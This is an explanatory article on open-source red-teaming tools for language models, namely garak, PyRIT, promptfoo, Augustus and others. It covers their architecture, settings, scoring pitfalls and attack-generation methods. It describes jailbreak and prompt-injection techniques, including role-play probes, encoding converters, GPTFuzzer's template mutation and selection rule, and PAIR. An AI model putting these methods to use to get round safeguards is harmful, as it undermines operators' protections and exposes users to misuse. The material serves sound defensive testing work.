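# Open tools for red-teaming and reverse-engineering large language models

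## What are these tools, and where did they come from?

Open-source red-teaming tools send a language model many prompts written to make it misbehave, then check each reply for signs of failure. Security teams run them before a chatbot goes live, and developers run them again when they change the model or its instructions. The best known are garak, backed by the chip company NVIDIA; PyRIT, from Microsoft; and promptfoo, now owned by OpenAI. Anyone can download the tools, read their code and add new attacks.

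### The basic terms

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of text, which sets the values of billions of internal numbers (the weights), and then trains it again to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Most people use one through a chat page. Businesses more often use an API, which lets their own software send text to the model and get text back. A business that builds a product this way is the model's operator, and it normally writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A bank's system prompt might tell the model to discuss only the bank's own accounts. Users don't usually see the system prompt. The model receives it in the same stream of text as the user's messages, and gives it priority only to the extent that it was trained to.

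Developers also train models to turn down some requests, such as requests for malware. A reply that does so is called a refusal. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. Many early jailbreaks asked the model to play a character who has no rules. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. The attacker can type this text into the chat or, in an indirect injection, leave it in a web page or email that the model will read later. The user is usually the victim of an indirect injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

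The target is whatever the tool attacks, which may be a bare model or a finished application with filters and databases around it. A tester with black-box access sees only the target's inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while producing a reply. Customers of a commercial API have black-box access, while anyone who downloads a model with published weights has white-box access to it. Most of the tools need only black-box access, so one program can test models from dozens of suppliers.

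Fuzzing is a term from software testing, where a tester feeds a program large numbers of altered or malformed inputs and watches for the ones that break it. The equivalent for a language model is to lower-case a prompt, paraphrase it, encode it, or translate it into another language and back. A component that makes such changes is called a converter.

Red teaming, which cybersecurity adopted from warfare, means attacking a system to expose its weaknesses (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024, *garak*). For language models, it usually means prompting the model to produce undesirable behaviour. Researchers who interviewed people who attack language models found five defining characteristics of the practice. According to NVIDIA, one is that the work is manual, so strictly speaking, software may not be able to do red teaming at all. The tools automate the repetitive part of the work but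 are still called red-teaming tools.

### What counts as a vulnerability

In ordinary software, a vulnerability is a weakness that an adversary can exploit. It normally comes from faulty code or a bad setting, which a programmer can fix. When a language model writes something it shouldn't, no line of code is wrong. The program has continued text, as it always does, and somebody objects to the continuation, so it is less clear what makes the output a flaw.

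Derczynski and colleagues argue that a flaw exists only relative to a policy, meaning the application builder's documented or otherwise known intentions for the model. They start from earlier work that traces attacks to a conflict between what the builder wants, what the user wants and what outside tools feed into the model. Without such intentions, an attacker has nothing to override, so they conclude that "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode". In their view, getting nasty text out of a model that nobody has set any rules for may be bad form, but it isn't a security issue.

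Whether a model's output is a flaw can depend on where the model is used, so the text alone may not be enough to judge it. For example, a bank's chatbot might, on request, write a short, urgent text message in which the bank's fraud department asks a customer to read back the passcode they have just received. That is a serious flaw, since the bank's official assistant is drafting scams in its name. But a novelist's writing assistant would be working as intended if it produced the same message for a chapter about a swindler.

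I think this is right about what an operator should worry about, and it

 explains why the same scan results can alarm one company and leave another unmoved. It is less convincing as an account of harm. A real swindler can claim to be a novelist, and the people who receive the message have no say in the assistant's policy. Model developers deal with this by setting rules of their own that apply across deployments, so a model with literally no policy is rarer than the argument might suggest.

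A red-teaming tool has to come with a definition of failure. When Derczynski and colleagues tested one of garak's attacks, they counted a reply as toxic if a classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) scored it above 0.5. That cutoff is the same whether the language model being tested is for a bank or a novelist. Anyone who runs the tool with its default settings accepts its definition of failure, even if they haven't read it.

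The garak developers have since started to build context into the software, though the feature was still experimental and incomplete in July 2026. Its guide, *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)*, uses "policy" in a different sense, to mean how a target behaves when nobody uses an adversarial technique on it. This matters because a jailbreak that produces hate speech has achieved nothing if the model will also produce it when a user just asks. The software keeps a tree of behaviours, marks each one as allowed, not allowed, or undecided, and can list the differences between two trees. In principle, a bank could write down what it permits, record what its chatbot does unprovoked, and compare the two before any attack begins. The developers do not yet have tests for every behaviour in the tree.

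### From network scanners to garak and PyRIT

The design of these tools owes a lot to two programs that have nothing to do with language models. One is Nmap, a network scanner that a programmer known as Fyodor introduced in 1997. It sends small packets of data to machines on a network and works out from the responses which machines are there and which services they run. Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak's mechanics on Nmap, and an older edition of NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* described the tool as "nmap for LLMs". Garak's probes send prompts instead of packets, and its detectors analyse the replies. A more general word for anything that decides whether a reply counts as a failure is a judge.

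The other ancestor is the Metasploit Framework, an open collection of exploits, which are working demonstrations that a known security hole can be used. When a contributor finds a new hole, they add one module, and everybody else can then test their own systems for it. Adding an attack to garak works in much the same way, with a contributor writing one new probe and leaving the rest of the code unchanged. NVIDIA now mentions both programs when it introduces garak, saying only that garak does "somewhat similar things".

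The caution is justified because the comparison with Nmap fails in important ways. A network port is open or closed, and Nmap can in principle try every port on a machine, but nobody can try every prompt. Derczynski and colleagues call the vulnerabilities of language models an open class, impossible to list in full even for a single model, so a scan that finds nothing is much weaker evidence of security than it would be on a network. Companies also update live models, so a prompt that works one day may fail the next. Even an unchanged model can respond differently to the same input, as Microsoft noted when it released PyRIT, whereas repeating an attack on traditional software tends to give similar results. Garak therefore sends each prompt five times by default.

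The architecture of these tools came from security software, but the idea of using one model to attack another came from machine-learning research. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues had one model write test questions for a second model and used a classifier to flag the offensive answers. They found tens of thousands of offensive answers from a large chatbot this way. Most of the later tools use the same arrangement of an attacker, a target and a judge.

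For a while, this kind of research was hard for others to use. Testers of image-recognition systems already had a shared library of attacks, but Derczynski and colleagues complain that testers of language models had to rewrite the code behind a paper themselves if the researchers hadn't published it. Published code often needed heavy modification before it would run against a different model. Much of the practical knowledge wasn't in papers anyway. The red teamers in one set of interviews named the online community, especially on Twitter and Discord, as their main source. Such informal knowledge is a poor basis for testing a product, because another team can't easily repeat the work and the results depend on who does it.

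garak was an attempt to put the scattered attacks in one place and make them run against anything that takes text in and gives text out. Its first packaged version dates from 12 June 2023, according to piwheels' *garak*, a list of the tool's releases, and the paper describing it followed a year later. The early collection already ranged widely. Some probes carried well-known jailbreaks, some tried to make the model repeat its training data, and one checked whether a model would recommend software packages that don't exist, since a criminal could register the invented name and wait for victims. By late 2026 the collection had passed 190 probes. The stated ambition of NVIDIA's *garak* is to "lift the LLM security poverty line", in other words to give decent testing to organisations that can't afford specialists.

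PyRIT, short for Python Risk Identification Tool, grew out of Microsoft's own red-teaming work. Microsoft had released an automation tool called Counterfit in 2021 for older kinds of machine learning, but found that it didn't suit generative models. Its red team began writing one-off scripts in 2022, kept the features that proved useful, and published the result on 22 February 2024, acknowledging garak and academic work on automated attacks. Microsoft's main argument for the tool was speed. In one exercise on a Copilot system, its team generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks. This is Microsoft's own account of the labour saved, and it gives no figure for how many real problems the prompts uncovered. Microsoft also said that PyRIT does not replace manual probing, which its team still needed for finding blind spots.

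The two tools originally worked differently. A garak user picks a target and by default runs every active probe against it. A PyRIT user began with their own goal, and the software pursued it over a conversation, choosing each message based on how the last reply had scored. An attack is adaptive if it changes in response to the target, and static if its prompts are fixed beforehand. The tools have since become more alike. garak has adaptive probes, and Microsoft's *PyRIT* now includes a command-line scanner for repeatable assessments and a graphical interface for manual exploration. Microsoft has also built PyRIT into its Azure cloud service, as it announced in *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025).

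### The main open tools in late 2026

Newer tools have borrowed freely from older ones. The security company Praetorian describes *Augustus* (2026) as a faster, sturdier scanner for production use, but its components have the same names as garak's (probes, detectors, generators, buffs, harnesses), many of its attacks are the same published ones, and promptfoo inspired one of its conversational strategies. Such borrowing is normal in open-source software, but it means that two tools that find the same weakness may have run the same attack, in which case the second result adds little. The advertised totals are also little help in choosing between tools. Praetorian compares its 210-odd probes with promptfoo's "119 plugins + 36 strategies", which count different things.

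Some of the tools do rather different jobs. Promptfoo combines red teaming with ordinary quality tests for applications, and developers can set it to run automatically whenever they change their code. Giskard generates test scenarios for agents, which are language models that can take actions through software tools, and warns users that a scan with no findings doesn't mean an agent is safe. Tencent's *A.I.G* (AI-Infra-Guard) is the most literally like Nmap. Besides testing for jailbreaks, it connects to running AI services, identifies the software behind them and checks it against a list of more than 1,600 known conventional vulnerabilities. It has no built-in login system, so Tencent tells users to keep it off public networks.

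Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a general framework for evaluating models and agents, and red teaming is one of its uses. Petri and OpenRT are related open tools. Petri, which Anthropic first released, uses one model to audit another's behaviour over long conversations. OpenRT is a research framework that gathers published attacks in a single codebase.

The table's release dates for promptfoo, Giskard, AI-Infra-Guard and Inspect come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which recorded them on 9 November 2026. These projects publish new versions every few weeks, so the dates quickly become outdated.

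| Tool | Maintainer | Main purpose | Licence | Latest release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| garak | NVIDIA and community | Scanning a model or application with a catalogue of probes | Apache 2.0 | 0.18.0 (late 2026) |
| PyRIT | Microsoft AI Red Team and community | Building and running single-turn and multi-turn attacks | MIT | 1.2.1 (late 2026) |
| promptfoo | Promptfoo, part of OpenAI | Quality tests and red teaming for applications | MIT | 0.125.1 (25 October 2026) |
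| Giskard | Giskard | Testing agents with generated scenarios | Apache 2.0 | giskard-agents 1.0.6, one component (25 October 2026) |
| Augustus | Praetorian | Scanning models in production settings | Apache 2.0 | 0.14.8 (23 July 2026) or later |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Tencent Zhuque Lab | Scanning agents and AI infrastructure; jailbreak tests | Apache 2.0 | 4.6.9 (5 November 2026) |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | General evaluation of models and agents | MIT | 0.3.288 (7 November 2026) |

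## How is a probing tool built from plugins?

Most of these tools have a small core and a large collection of plugins, which are replaceable components that the core can load without changes to its own code. One plugin might hold a set of jailbreak prompts, while another might send text to a particular company's API. Garak has a separate kind of plugin for each job, which makes it a good tool to start with.

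Garak has six kinds of plugin. Probes supply the test prompts. Generators connect garak to the target, which generates the replies. Buffs are converters, which alter the prompts, and detectors are judges, which score the replies. A harness runs the probes and detectors in the right order, and an evaluator turns the detectors' scores into results.

### One garak run, from command to report

A user starts a run with a command that names a type of target, such as OpenAI's API, and usually a particular model. garak looks for each remaining setting first in the command, then in a configuration file the user specifies for that run, then in a standing file in the user's settings folder, and last in its central defaults and the defaults in each plugin's code. It uses the first value it finds. Two people who type the same command on different machines can therefore run different tests.

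The settings include which probes to run. Under garak's *run.spec selection grammar*, a user can select probes by name or tag and exclude them with a leading minus sign. If the user selects nothing, garak runs every active probe. Each probe's author labels it active or inactive, and an inactive probe runs only if a user requests it by its full name. Garak then checks the request against its plugin registry to get the final list, as *run.spec resolution* describes.

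One entry on that list might be a probe that tries to get a Windows 10 product key from the target through a role-play about a grandmother. The probe creates a record, called an attempt, for each prompt. Any buffs the user has chosen then rewrite the prompts, and garak drops the original wording unless it is set to keep it. The generator then sends each prompt to the target. Some services return only one reply per request, so garak repeats requests to them until it has the usual five replies.

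Detectors then evaluate the replies. The default harness in garak runs one probe at a time and reads two settings from it, a primary detector and any optional extended detectors. For the product-key probe, the primary detector looks for text in the format of a Windows key, and the extended detector checks whether the model's safeguards failed. A model that plays the grandmother but never produces a key passes the first check and may well fail the second. Garak runs only the primary detectors by default because that is faster, so a user who keeps the defaults never sees when the two disagree. If a user names the detectors directly, garak switches to a harness that uses those instead of the ones the probes recommend.

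Last, the evaluator compares each score with a cutoff and counts the failures. According to garak's *Reporting*, the main report file marks each attempt as unsent, answered or judged, and adds a summary line whenever a probe and detector pair finishes. A separate hit log lists only the successful attacks, and a web page summarises the run. Garak separately counts replies it couldn't score, so that a broken connection isn't mistaken for good behaviour by the model. Readers can check a detector's judgements against the target's replies in the report.

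### What a contributor has to write

The plugins fit together because every plugin of a given kind extends the same base class, a code template that others build on. Garak's base class for probes contains the code that creates attempts, applies buffs, sends prompts and collects replies. A new probe inherits this code, so its author writes only the parts that differ. Garak's developers advise people extending it to "override as little as possible".

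For a simple probe, the author supplies a list of prompts, names a primary detector, and fills in descriptive fields. These include a one-line goal, a link to the paper or post the attack comes from, and a label for whether the probe belongs in default scans. If the author forgets to name a detector, the base class uses one that fails every reply, which makes the mistake hard to miss. Only an attack that can't be written as a list of prompts, such as one that reacts to the target's replies, needs new probing code.

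Getting a probe into the official collection is harder. In *Writing a Probe*, garak's maintainers ask for something new, backed by a research article or experiments showing that it works, and they treat 30 prompts as a reasonable minimum. These standards are justified because garak gives each probe a percentage score however many prompts it contains, so a probe with a single prompt can look as authoritative as one with hundreds. Every probe in the default scan also adds to the time and money each user spends.

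Contributors can first test their code against dummy plugins. One dummy target returns empty text and one dummy detector passes everything, so a new probe can run from start to finish without a model. This catches crashes but can't show whether the attack works. To test that, the guide suggests trying the probe on Llama-2-7b-chat, which it calls "notoriously tricky". That model came out in 2023, and a probe that works on it may fail on a model from late 2026.

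A user can add a target without programming if the application accepts ordinary web requests. They write a short configuration file with the address, the access key, a template showing where the prompt goes, and the name of the response field that holds the reply. For anything more complicated, a contributor extends the base class for generators and writes one function, which takes a prompt and returns a list of replies.

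Much of the remaining work is handling errors. The example in garak's *Let's build a generator!* connects to a commercial model host, so requests can fail when credit runs out, the host goes down, or a rate limit is reached. The developers tell contributors to wait and retry after a temporary error, and to return an empty result if the target can't answer a prompt at all. They point out that runs can take days, so a brief network fault shouldn't end one.

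### How quickly a run grows

Suppose a probe has 40 prompts. The user chooses three converters, each of which makes one version of every prompt, and asks for five replies to each version. The target has to produce

40 prompts × 3 versions × 5 replies = 600 replies.

If the user also turns on a second judge, both judges evaluate all 600 replies and return 1,200 verdicts. garak's *reading the results* gives a smaller example, in which several detectors check the same twenty replies.

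The next table starts from this hypothetical run and makes one change at a time.

| Change | Replies from the target | Verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 600 | 1,200 |
| Keep the original wording as a fourth version | 800 | 1,600 |
| Ask for six replies instead of five | 720 | 1,440 |
| Add ten prompts | 750 | 1,500 |
| Add a third judge | 600 | 1,800 |
| Test a second target | 1,200 | 2,400 |

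A third judge needs no new replies, and it adds almost no time if it only searches for keywords. If the judge is itself a language model, however, it adds 600 model calls, as many as the attack made. Converters differ in the same way. Changing a prompt to lower case requires no model calls, but a converter that uses a model to paraphrase adds 40, one for each original prompt.

If each of garak's roughly 190 probes had 40 prompts, a full scan with five replies per prompt would produce 38,000 replies, even without converters. At four seconds per reply, generating them one at a time would take about 42 hours. Garak can send many prompts in parallel, which shortens the scan but doesn't reduce its cost. Real probes vary widely in size, and adaptive ones don't fit the formula because the number of messages depends on how the target responds.

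The 1,200 verdicts in the example are also easy to overinterpret. They consist of two verdicts on each of 600 replies, and those replies all derive from the same 40 prompts. If the prompts are poor, sending each one five times won't make up for that.

### How PyRIT arranges the same parts

In garak, the harness coordinates the run, while in PyRIT a component called an attack does most of the coordination. The attack takes a prompt from a dataset, passes it through any converters, sends it to a target, and gives the reply to a scorer. A bad scorer can miscount successes in a simple scan, but in a conversation it can also misdirect the attack, because the score helps determine the next message.

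Microsoft calls each component a "Lego-brick" and wants users to be able to swap any of them. One converter deliberately leaves the prompt unchanged, and one target only prints what it receives, so a tester can see exactly what an attack would send before sending it.

PyRIT defines a target unusually broadly, as anything that accepts a prompt. To test for indirect prompt injection, an attack might put a document in an online storage account, which counts as one target, and then ask a model, a second target, to read it. Converters and scorers that rely on a language model also reach that model through a target. So a test may use three targets but attack only one of them.

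The other big difference is PyRIT's memory, a database that holds conversations, scores and results. Garak writes its report mainly for people and programs to read afterwards, while PyRIT's components read the memory during the attack, because many models need to receive the earlier messages again with each new one. The database can sit on one tester's computer, or a team can share it through Microsoft's cloud. The database also stores harmful text and anything the target leaked, so the team has to control who can open it.

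Version 1.0.0 of PyRIT, which Microsoft released on 24 July 2026, reorganised the tool around registries. A registry is a list in which the program looks up components by name, and PyRIT now has registries for attack techniques, targets, converters and scorers. A team can register its test chatbot once, and Microsoft's command-line scanner can then find it without a new script. Microsoft also renamed some of the main concepts, removed the older interfaces and changed how the memory stores conversations, so users had to convert their old scripts and saved results.

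### How promptfoo crosses risks with delivery methods

Promptfoo users describe the whole test in a configuration file that names the target and lists plugins and strategies. Each plugin generates test cases for one risk, such as revealing another customer's data. Each strategy is a way of delivering those test cases, such as encoding them or spreading them over a conversation. Promptfoo applies every strategy to every plugin's test cases unless the user limits it.

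A promptfoo example file, copied on the code-hosting site DagsHub, gives the formula for the number of tests: tests per plugin × plugins × (1 + strategies). The 1 stands for the test cases in their original form. With eight plugins, the default five tests each, and two strategies that rewrite them, a bank would get 5 × 8 × 3 = 120 tests. Running them in three languages would bring the total to 360, and testing the chatbot as both an ordinary customer and an administrator would double that to 720.

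Even that understates the work, because a single test can involve many messages. Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes a process in which the software evaluates each reply and, if the attack failed, writes a follow-up that takes the earlier attempts into account. It stops when it finds a vulnerability or reaches its limit.

Many garak probes contain prompts written in advance. Promptfoo usually has a language model write new ones, guided by a "purpose", a description of the application and its users. The same description guides the grading. Promptfoo can therefore test the operator's own rules, which garak's default scan mostly can't do. But a careless description weakens both the attacks and the grading. If a bank's description omits the rule that customers may see only their own accounts, the model is less likely to attack that boundary, and the grader is less likely to flag the chatbot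 for crossing it.

Users can extend Promptfoo by writing as little as one sentence. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* describes how to add a custom policy, such as a ban on disclosing another customer's order, which then gets its own set of tests. A full custom plugin consists of two written instructions, one for a model that writes attacks and one for a model that grades the replies. Writing these takes no programming, but the results depend heavily on the model that reads them. Promptfoo offers a remote service to write the attacks and warns that results from a user's own local model are generally poor.

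The three tools use different words for many of the same jobs.

| Job | garak | PyRIT | promptfoo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connect to the system under test | Generator | Target | Target, or provider |
| Supply test prompts | Probe | Dataset | Plugin |
| State the behaviour the attack is after | Intent | Objective | Plugin, or custom policy |
| Rewrite a prompt | Buff | Converter | Strategy |
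| Run an attack over several turns | Probe | Attack | Strategy |
| Judge a reply | Detector | Scorer | Grader |
| Coordinate the run | Harness | Attack, or scenario for a whole suite | Promptfoo client |
| Keep the record | Report and hit log | Memory | Saved evaluation and report |

A few of these terms are easy to confuse. In garak, the generator connects to the system under attack, whereas in a promptfoo custom plugin the generator writes the attacks. PyRIT also had "strategies" until version 1.0, when Microsoft renamed them "techniques".

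### Augustus, a compiled scanner

Garak and PyRIT are Python programs, so a user needs a working Python installation and their supporting packages. Augustus is a scanner written in Go, a language that compiles a whole program into one file. A tester can copy that file to a locked-down server and run it.

Garak can find plugins by searching its folders for classes that extend the right base class. *Augustus* is a compiled program with no such folders to search, so each plugin contains a short function that adds it to a central registry when the program starts. Someone who writes a new probe in Go has to rebuild the program before using it. Augustus also accepts probes as structured text templates, which are easier to write.

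The developers test their Go components against the Python versions. This is a sensible precaution when rewriting a tool in another language, because a small difference in how a detector matches text could change the results without causing an error.

### Tags and context-aware scanning

Garak tags its probes so that a manager can check whether the company has covered prompt injection without having to interpret 190 probe names. Some tags refer to the Top 10 risks for language-model applications published by OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. Others refer to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, or to CWE, a standard list of software and hardware weaknesses. NVIDIA also lists tags for the EU AI Act and for a set of red-teaming techniques.

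Tags let a user run only certain probes, for example those tagged `owasp:llm01` for prompt injection, or run everything and group the results by one of the lists. The product-key probe has tags for AVID and OWASP, among others, so the same result can appear under different headings in different reports.

The way probes are grouped affects the scores in a garak report, because by default each group gets the score of its worst probe. Suppose a target resists four probes 95%, 90%, 85% and 30% of the time. A taxonomy that puts all four together produces one group at 30%, while one that separates the weakest probe produces two groups, at 85% and 30%, so the same target looks weak in only half of its groups. Derczynski and colleagues therefore tell users to choose a taxonomy that suits the application. A tag also shows only that some probe relates to a risk. A company could show an auditor one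 passing probe under each of the ten OWASP headings without having tested the ten risks thoroughly.

Tags describe a finished probe, but Garak's experimental context-aware scanning separates an attack's technique (how it works) from its intent (what it is meant to obtain). The grandmother role-play is a technique, and obtaining a product key is an intent. Many older probes bind one technique to one intent, so a tester has to write another probe to find out whether the role-play would also produce hate speech.

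In the newer design, garak has a catalogue of intents under the headings Chat, Tasks, Meta and Safety. Each intent has a code, such as `S005` for toxicity or `S005hate` for hate speech in particular, and a short phrase that states the request. A special kind of probe wraps each phrase in its technique, and the harness picks the detectors that match the intent. The report can then show a grid of techniques against intents. A tester might learn that a model resists role-play when the subject is violence but complies when it is software keys.

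The feature doesn't infer the context by itself. If the user specifies nothing, it tests the whole Safety heading, whether the target belongs to a bank or a novelist. The code for ignoring existing instructions, `T009ignore`, comes under Tasks, so an operator whose main worry is that users will override its system prompt has to specify that intent or rely on the ordinary probes. Some intents have no detector yet.

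PyRIT's developers ran into the same problem. They had used one kind of object for both the goal of an attack and the wording of a prompt. PyRIT's *Releases* explains that version 0.10.0 separated the two. Promptfoo makes a similar division between plugins and strategies. This design seems right, because testers often learn about a new delivery method and a new harm at different times.

### What the design makes easier

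The most obvious benefit of plugins is reuse. If each script ran one attack against one kind of target, a team would need 3,800 scripts to run 190 attacks against 20 kinds of target. With a shared interface, it needs 190 probes and 20 connectors. When a new model appears, adding one connector makes all the compatible attacks available. Not every pair works, since an attack that uses images can't test a model that reads only text.

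Published attacks also spread quickly between tools. Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* documents PyRIT tests based on garak's idea of hiding requests in encoded text, and PyRIT 1.0 added more of garak's techniques. A developer can turn a published list of jailbreak prompts into a garak probe with a single file.

Regression tests, which a team repeats after every change to check that old faults haven't returned, may be the most useful result for a company. Promptfoo's Retry strategy puts previously failed test cases back into the suite, and Promptfoo can label each run with the version of the application's code. If a developer edits the bank's system prompt and the chatbot starts disclosing account details again, the team can find out before customers do. However, regression tests are bad at finding new faults. A chatbot can also pass by luck because its answers vary, so one clean run after a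 fix is weak evidence that the fault is gone.

### What the design makes worse

Plugins come from many people and vary in quality. Garak's rules for new probes are reasonable, but the maintainers' automatic tests mostly check that a plugin runs and has documentation, so passing them doesn't show that its detector recognises a real failure. In Augustus, the detectors for one kind of image attack are only placeholders, which someone choosing a scanner by the length of its feature list could easily miss.

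Default settings can determine whether a model passes a garak scan. By default, garak leaves out inactive probes and extended detectors. Where possible, it gives chat models a stock system prompt that says little more than that the model is an AI. Its base connector also asks for replies of at most 150 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), roughly a long paragraph. A model that opens with a lengthy warning and then answers the harmful question might reach the limit before it gets to the harmful part. Each of these defaults saves time or makes setup easier, but because of them, a report that a model passed garak means very little unless it includes the settings.

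Promptfoo has the same difficulty. Its *Getting started* guide tells users who are unsure which plugins to pick to stay with the default set. That is fair advice for a first run, but the users most likely to follow it are also the least able to tell what the default set leaves out.

Results also change when the tool does. The developers of garak say they care more about discovery than benchmarking and are "comfortable with providing moving targets". New probes join the default scan, and old ones change. In October 2025, *Fix/recommended detector migration* (patriciapampanelli, 2025) moved the remaining older probes to the present system of primary and extended detectors. Such a change can alter which detectors run even if the prompts stay the same. So if a company's chatbot scores worse in December than in June, the chatbot may be weaker, or the company may just be using a newer version of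 garak. To find out, the company would have to test both versions of the chatbot with the same version of garak and the same settings.

It is a mistake to test the wrong layer of an application. A bank's chatbot, for example, combines a model with a system prompt, perhaps a filter on what users type, a connection to account records, and another filter on what goes out. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* lets the user test either a bare model or a model combined with guardrails, and the results can differ greatly. If the bank tests only the bare model, it may spend weeks on jailbreaks that its filters already stop. It would also miss any flaw in how the application handles account records, because the bare model has no access to them.

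The connector can also fail in subtler ways. Many applications return the visible reply in one field and a list of actions in another. A connector that reads only the first field will send the grader the reply but omit the actions, such as a money transfer. One of Promptfoo's sample scripts returns the text "No response received" if it can't find the field it expects. If a user copies the script and gets the field name wrong, the grader will receive that harmless text after every attack, and the chatbot could pass the entire test without any of its replies being graded.

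Promptfoo and PyRIT can operate an application through a web browser, which is slower but much closer to what a customer sees. With any connector, it is worth first sending a few ordinary questions and comparing the logged replies with those on the screen.

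## How do the tools produce and vary their test prompts?

Once a tool is properly connected to its target, the results depend on the prompts it sends. The simplest method sends prewritten prompts. Other methods write new prompts during the test, using the target's replies or even its weights. These attacks are generally stronger, but they cost more and are harder to repeat.

In the table below, a goal is one thing the attacker wants, such as getting a bank's chatbot to draft a scam message, and a query is one prompt sent to the target. The larger figures come from tests on models released in 2023 and 2024.

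| Method | What it uses from the target | Access | Typical cost per goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed collection | Nothing | Black-box | One query per prompt |
| Converter | Nothing | Black-box | One query per rewritten prompt |
| Fuzzing | A verdict on each reply | Black-box | Tens to hundreds of queries |
| Attacker model | The replies and their scores | Black-box | About 10 to 120 queries |
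| Gradient search | Gradients calculated from the weights | White-box | About 256,000 queries |
| Trained attacker | The replies, and sometimes rewards during training | Black-box | A few queries per conversation, plus the cost of training |

### Fixed collections

A fixed collection is a list of prompts that the tool sends regardless of how the target replies. In 2024, for example, one of garak's probes held 666 jailbreaks that people had shared online. Every target gets the same prompts, so a tester can easily compare two models or two versions of one model.

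Collections of test prompts go stale, a problem Derczynski and colleagues call dataset rot. Once a collection is public, developers fix the failures it reveals, and its text may end up in the training data of later models. Scores improve, but fewer and fewer of the prompts resemble current attacks, and a high score may only mean that the model was trained on the prompts.

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a jailbreak that worked on an early version of GPT-3.5 but failed on an updated one. With some text added to the beginning, it worked on both. The update had blocked the original prompt without removing the weakness behind it, so a tool that sent only that prompt would have reported that the problem was fixed.

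A collection can also work much better against one model than another. Yu and colleagues gathered 77 jailbreak templates from the internet, each with a slot for a harmful question, and tried each template with 100 questions. The best template worked on 99 of the questions against ChatGPT, but the best against Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model that Meta had trained heavily to refuse, worked on only 20. Against the Llama model, 47 of the templates never worked.

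Old prompts are still worth sending because many real attackers copy what they find online, and anybody can exploit a chatbot that is vulnerable to a well-known jailbreak. But passing such a test is weak evidence that the chatbot would resist an attacker who changes the wording.

### Converters

Converters are an easy way to change a prompt's wording. They work because a model usually learns to read more kinds of text than it learns to refuse. Its general training may include many languages and encodings, while its safety training is mostly in ordinary English. The model may therefore answer a request in another form that it would refuse in English.

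A converter needs no more access than a fixed collection, and each version costs one query to the target.

The main weakness is that the converter doesn't measure whether its changes help. A target that can't decode a message may reply with nonsense, which the tool could record as successful resistance. Paraphrasing or translation can also change the request so much that the target answers a different, harmless question. A tester should first send ordinary questions in each format to check that the target can read it.

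More rewriting doesn't necessarily help either. Yu and colleagues tested an earlier method that has ChatGPT rewrite the best human-written template five times. It did about as well as the human-written templates, which they attribute partly to the lack of feedback on which changes worked.

### Fuzzing with a pool of prompts

Yu and colleagues' GPTFuzzer adds that feedback. They based it on AFL, a fuzzer for ordinary software. AFL alters an input, runs the program, and keeps the altered version if it causes a crash or reaches code that no earlier input had reached. GPTFuzzer has no access to the target's internals, so it keeps a prompt only if a judge classifies the target's response as compliant.

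The process starts with a pool of human-written templates, called seeds. In each round, the program selects a seed and has a language model change it in one of five ways. The model can write a new template in the same style, combine two templates, add text at the beginning, shorten the template, or rephrase it. The program puts a question into the new template, sends the resulting prompt to the target, and has the judge evaluate the response. It adds templates that work to the pool and discards the rest.

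The program has to divide its queries between seeds that have done well and seeds that it has hardly tried. One of the selection rules that Yu and colleagues tested gives each seed a score:

score = r̄ + c × √(2 ln N ÷ (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the average reward the seed has earned, N is the number of rounds, and n is the number of times the program has selected that seed. The square root term is a bonus for rarely selected seeds, and the constant c scales it.

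Suppose a tester starts with three templates, A, B and C, tries each new template on ten questions, and sets c at 0.5. The reward is the share of the ten questions on which the new template works, and it goes to the seed the template came from. N is the number of rounds so far, including the current one. The results in this example are invented.

| Round | Scores before selection | Seed and change | Result | Pool afterwards |
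| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B and C: 0 | A (chosen at random), rephrased to make A1 | Works on 3 of 10 | A, B, C, A1 |
| 2 | A: 0.72; B, C and A1: 0.59 | A, shortened to make A2 | Works on 0 of 10 | A, B, C, A1 |
| 3 | B, C and A1: 0.74; A: 0.58 | B (chosen at random from the three), combined with A1 to make B1 | Works on 6 of 10 | A, B, C, A1, B1 |

The program goes back to A in round 2 because A has already produced something that works. A2 then fails, which halves A's average reward to 0.15, while the bonus for the untried seeds keeps growing, so the program tries B in round 3. B would lead in round 4 with a score of 1.19. So far the test has used 30 queries to the target and three calls to the model that rewrites templates.

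This rule can still spend too long on the descendants of one early success. The final version of GPTFuzzer treats the pool as a family tree, sometimes goes back to an older template, and gives smaller rewards as the line of descent gets longer. After 50,000 queries to Llama-2-7B-Chat, its best template worked on 60% of the questions, compared with 55% for the best template from the simpler rule and 37% for the best from random selection.

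The starting seeds made a large difference to GPTFuzzer's results. Yu and colleagues tested it on the 46 questions for which all 77 human-written templates had failed against Llama-2-7B-Chat, allowing 500 queries per question. Starting from the five most successful templates, GPTFuzzer succeeded on all 46 questions, with an average of about 22 queries. Starting from the 47 templates that had never worked, it succeeded on only 21 and needed about 359 queries. Still, 21 is a lot of successes from templates that a tester might have deleted as useless. The average of 22 also excludes the 7,700 queries used to find the five best templates.

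Fuzzing rarely finds a completely new kind of attack, because the new templates tend to resemble the old ones. The question inside the template also stays the same, so a filter that searches for its keywords might block every version. The verdict on each attempt is just yes or no, so the program discards near misses along with total failures. A company that notices thousands of similar queries may also block the account sending them.

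### Attacker models that read the replies

A target model's refusal often indicates what triggered it, but GPTFuzzer uses only the verdict on whether the attack succeeded. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), introduced by Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, instead gives the reply itself to an attacker model.

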